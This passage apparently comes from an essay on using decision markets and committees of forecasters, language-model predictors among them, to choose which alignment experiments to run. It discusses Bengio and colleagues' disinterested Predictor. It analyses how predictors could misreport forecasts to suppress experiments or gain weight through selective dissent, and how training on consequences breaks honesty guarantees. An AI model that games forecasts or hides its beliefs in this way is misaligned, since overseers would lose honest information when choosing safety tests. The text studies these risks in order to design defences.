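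A team that rewards its predictors with weight in the committee can't copy this scaling directly, because multiplying a logarithmic score by ten raises the forecast probability to the tenth power. If a predictor gave "yes" a 5% chance and the answer was "yes", the predictor's weight would be multiplied by 0.05¹⁰, about one ten-trillionth, before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. It is better to use the scaled scores for pay and ordinary Bayesian updating for weights, although members who care about their weight will still have a reason to misreport.

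Chen, Kash and colleagues think it is hard to make the lottery believable, since no manager wants to hire the slower developer. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that forecasters don't need to know the exact rule, as long as they trust that every option has a chance of being chosen. That trust should be easier to establish for experiments than for hiring, because a randomly drawn experiment is rarely a disaster and a team may already be drawing some by lot to check for shared errors.

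*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) notes that if everyone reports at the same time without seeing the other reports, their uncertainty about one another can replace the lottery under certain technical conditions. This is a second reason to seal forecasts, besides keeping them independent. Sealing may help less in a committee of similar language models, whose members could predict one another's forecasts fairly well.

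*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of something the decision maker will observe whichever option they choose. An alignment team could run every candidate experiment on a small model, score the forecasts of those results, and reserve the large model for the chosen experiments. But this rewards forecasters for accuracy about small models. Insecure code caused almost no broad misalignment in GPT-4o-mini, so the small-model scores would have given little information about who could forecast the effect in GPT-4o.

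None of this accounts for predictors' outside interests, which Chen, Kash and colleagues leave out of their analysis. In the lottery example, the advantage of honesty over exaggeration is only 0.0025. Exaggerating raises the chance of running Experiment 7 from 10% to 90%, so it would again be the better strategy for any predictor who values running that experiment at more than about 0.003.

A lottery limits what a forecaster can achieve by lying. Suppose a team picks 18 experiments from a pool of 200 by score and draws two more at random from the rest. A forecaster who has pushed an experiment to the bottom of the ranking still faces a 1% chance that the team will run it. That does little to deter someone from suppressing a single experiment, but someone who has suppressed 50 faces a 47% chance that the team will draw at least one.

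### A decision market for replications

*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of using a decision market to choose which published studies to repeat. The candidates were 41 social-science experiments published in *PNAS*, all run on Amazon's online labour platform, Mechanical Turk. For each study, the researchers picked one significant finding, which would count as replicated if a new, usually much larger experiment found a significant effect in the same direction.

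The forecasters were 162 social scientists. Each first gave a probability for every study in an unpaid survey. They then received 100 tokens, worth $50, and traded for two weeks in November 2021. A share in a study paid out if it replicated, so its price served as the market's forecast. Everyone knew the selection rule:

- The 12 studies with the highest final prices and the 12 with the lowest would be repeated. A correct share in one of these paid one token.
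- Two of the remaining 17 would be drawn by lot. A correct share in one of these paid 17/2 = 8.5 tokens.
- Shares in the other 15 paid nothing.

A study in the middle group had a 2 in 17 chance of selection, and 2/17 × 8.5 = 1, so a correct share was worth one token on average wherever the study ranked.

| | Average forecast | Replicated |
|---|---|---|
| 12 highest prices | 87% | 10 of 12 (83%) |
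| 12 lowest prices | 30% | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| 2 drawn by lot | | 0 of 2 |

The correlation between price and outcome was 0.51, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.71. Holzmeister and colleagues call this suggestive evidence because it missed the strict significance threshold they had set in advance. They had expected a correlation of about 0.67, partly because picking the highest and lowest prices should make a correlation easier to detect.

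The unpaid survey did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.48. Its mean squared error was 0.202, compared with 0.188 for the market and about 0.25 for someone who knew the overall replication rate and forecast it for every study. The researchers conclude that a simple poll may be a good substitute for a market, which takes more work.

The study shows that a team can run a decision market with a lottery and get useful forecasts from it. It can't show that the lottery stopped traders from manipulating prices, because there was no market without a lottery to compare it with. The close match between the survey and the prices (a correlation of 0.90) gives no sign of large-scale manipulation, but few traders can have had much to gain from manipulation beyond their $50.

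The selection rule was also nearly the opposite of choosing by disagreement, because it favoured the studies the market was most confident about. Holzmeister and colleagues chose this rule to test the forecasts, and they suggest that replicating studies priced near 50% might be more informative. The forecasters' separate survey answers could show which of those studies they disagreed about.

### A predictor without a stake

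An alternative to rewarding predictors for honesty is to build a predictor that has no preferences about what happens. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that this is possible for the Predictor, the forecasting part of the Scientist AI that Bengio and others proposed in 2025. The Predictor takes a question and returns a probability. Its training pushes it towards the posterior that follows from a broad prior and a given dataset. The dataset records most text as somebody's claim, so the Predictor takes it as fact that the source made the claim but has to infer whether the claim is true.

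Their safety argument has three steps. First, the posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so it is a target with no preference about what its answers bring about. Second, the harms they consider would take many coordinated wrong answers, and very few of the predictors with a given level of accuracy would make exactly those mistakes. Third, training contains no signal that favours those few. The result is an upper limit:

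chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both to be small, but write that neither can be computed directly in practice.

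The argument depends on how the Predictor gets its data:

- The dataset stays fixed during a training run.
- Nothing in training may reward or select a Predictor for the consequences of its deployed answers. This also rules out choosing between saved versions by their errors after deployment.
- Nobody has selected the observations in order to make the resulting predictions cause a particular effect. The paper considers this hard to do and very unlikely to happen by accident, but leaves such attacks outside its analysis.

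If someone later observes the consequences of a prediction, the observation may enter a larger dataset for a new training run.

### What happens when forecasts choose the data

Bengio and colleagues don't analyse a loop in which forecasts determine which experiments supply the next round of data, so any claim about what their conditions imply for such a loop is an inference from their paper.

The loop can meet the first condition if the team trains a new Predictor from fresh random weights after every round. If training continued from the previous Predictor, any dangerous pattern there would carry over, and R would no longer describe an untrained starting point. Retraining from scratch every time would be expensive.

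Choosing experiments by forecast doesn't in itself bias an exact posterior. Let e be the chosen experiment, r its result and T a theory. Then

P(T | e, r, past data) ∝ P(T | past data) × P(e | past data) × P(r | e, T)

If the choice of experiment depends only on past data, the middle factor is the same for every theory and cancels. It doesn't cancel if the choice also reflects something the dataset leaves out, such as a human forecaster's private knowledge. Even when the factor cancels, a real Predictor only approximates the posterior, so it may learn badly from an unrepresentative set of experiments, as the straight line did when all the measurements came from the ends of the curve.

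Missing data are a bigger problem. If a mistaken forecast keeps an experiment out of the dataset, the next Predictor may repeat the mistake. This wouldn't count as a failure under the theorem, which measures danger against the posterior, not the truth. The paper says that whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard is a separate question.

The fifth step of the loop, reweighting, conflicts most directly with the second condition because it gives more influence to predictors that did well on experiments their own forecasts helped to select. Suppose a predictor dissents on subjects where it is accurate and agrees with the others where it is weak. The team will mostly test it on the subjects where it is accurate, so it will gain weight faster than an equally skilled predictor that reports its beliefs on every subject. Repeated selection would favour this pattern even if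 nobody intended it.

Decision-market payments conflict with the same condition. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies decision markets to learning programs, using the payment as a training signal. Training a Predictor on such payments would mean training it on what happened after its forecasts were used. A team would have to choose between a predictor rewarded for honesty and one with no reward that depends on its influence.

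Whether the argument applies also depends on how many errors the harm requires. Bengio and colleagues illustrate their second step with a chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, which would take about 10,000 separate misjudgements by the Predictor meant to screen its replies. A single false forecast can be enough to keep an experiment out of the ranking. Their argument would therefore apply to a long campaign of concealment, but one well-placed omission might not be rare enough for it to apply.

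### Separating the predictor from the selection code

Bengio and colleagues want any goal-directed behaviour to be in explicit code that people can audit, while the Predictor only answers questions. For choosing experiments, the Predictor would supply probabilities, and a short program would compute the scores, run the lottery and pick the winners. Anyone could then check the formula and rerun the ranking, and the choice couldn't depend on a hidden preference inside the program. The team could also change the rule without retraining the Predictor.

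The program can also ask questions whose answers don't depend on the forecast. For example, it can ask what a test for deception in a certain model would show if the team ran it, rather than whether the team will find deception in that model this year. A forecast of 0% on the second question could mean that nobody runs the test, which would make the forecast correct, but a forecast of 40% could get the test run and might also be correct. The paper calls for explicit, audited criteria when several answers are consistent with their own effects, but here it is simpler to ask the first question.

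But the program still computes its scores from the forecasts. The false 5% and the false 95% would change the ranking just as much, and auditors would find nothing wrong with the code. Separation also doesn't address human members' interests or gaps in the data. The guarantee covers only a single Predictor, not a committee, and the paper leaves interactions among several Predictors to future work. The guarantee also doesn't apply to today's language models, since the design excludes starting from one.

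The selection program can at least recalculate the ranking leaving out one predictor at a time. If one predictor reports 95% and three report 5%, removing the dissenter lowers the expected gain from 0.56 bits to zero. The team then knows that the experiment's rank depends on one forecast, and can ask for the reasoning behind it before paying for the experiment. This check can't detect false agreement. If the dissenter hides their belief and reports 5% like the others, the expected gain is zero whichever predictor is left out.
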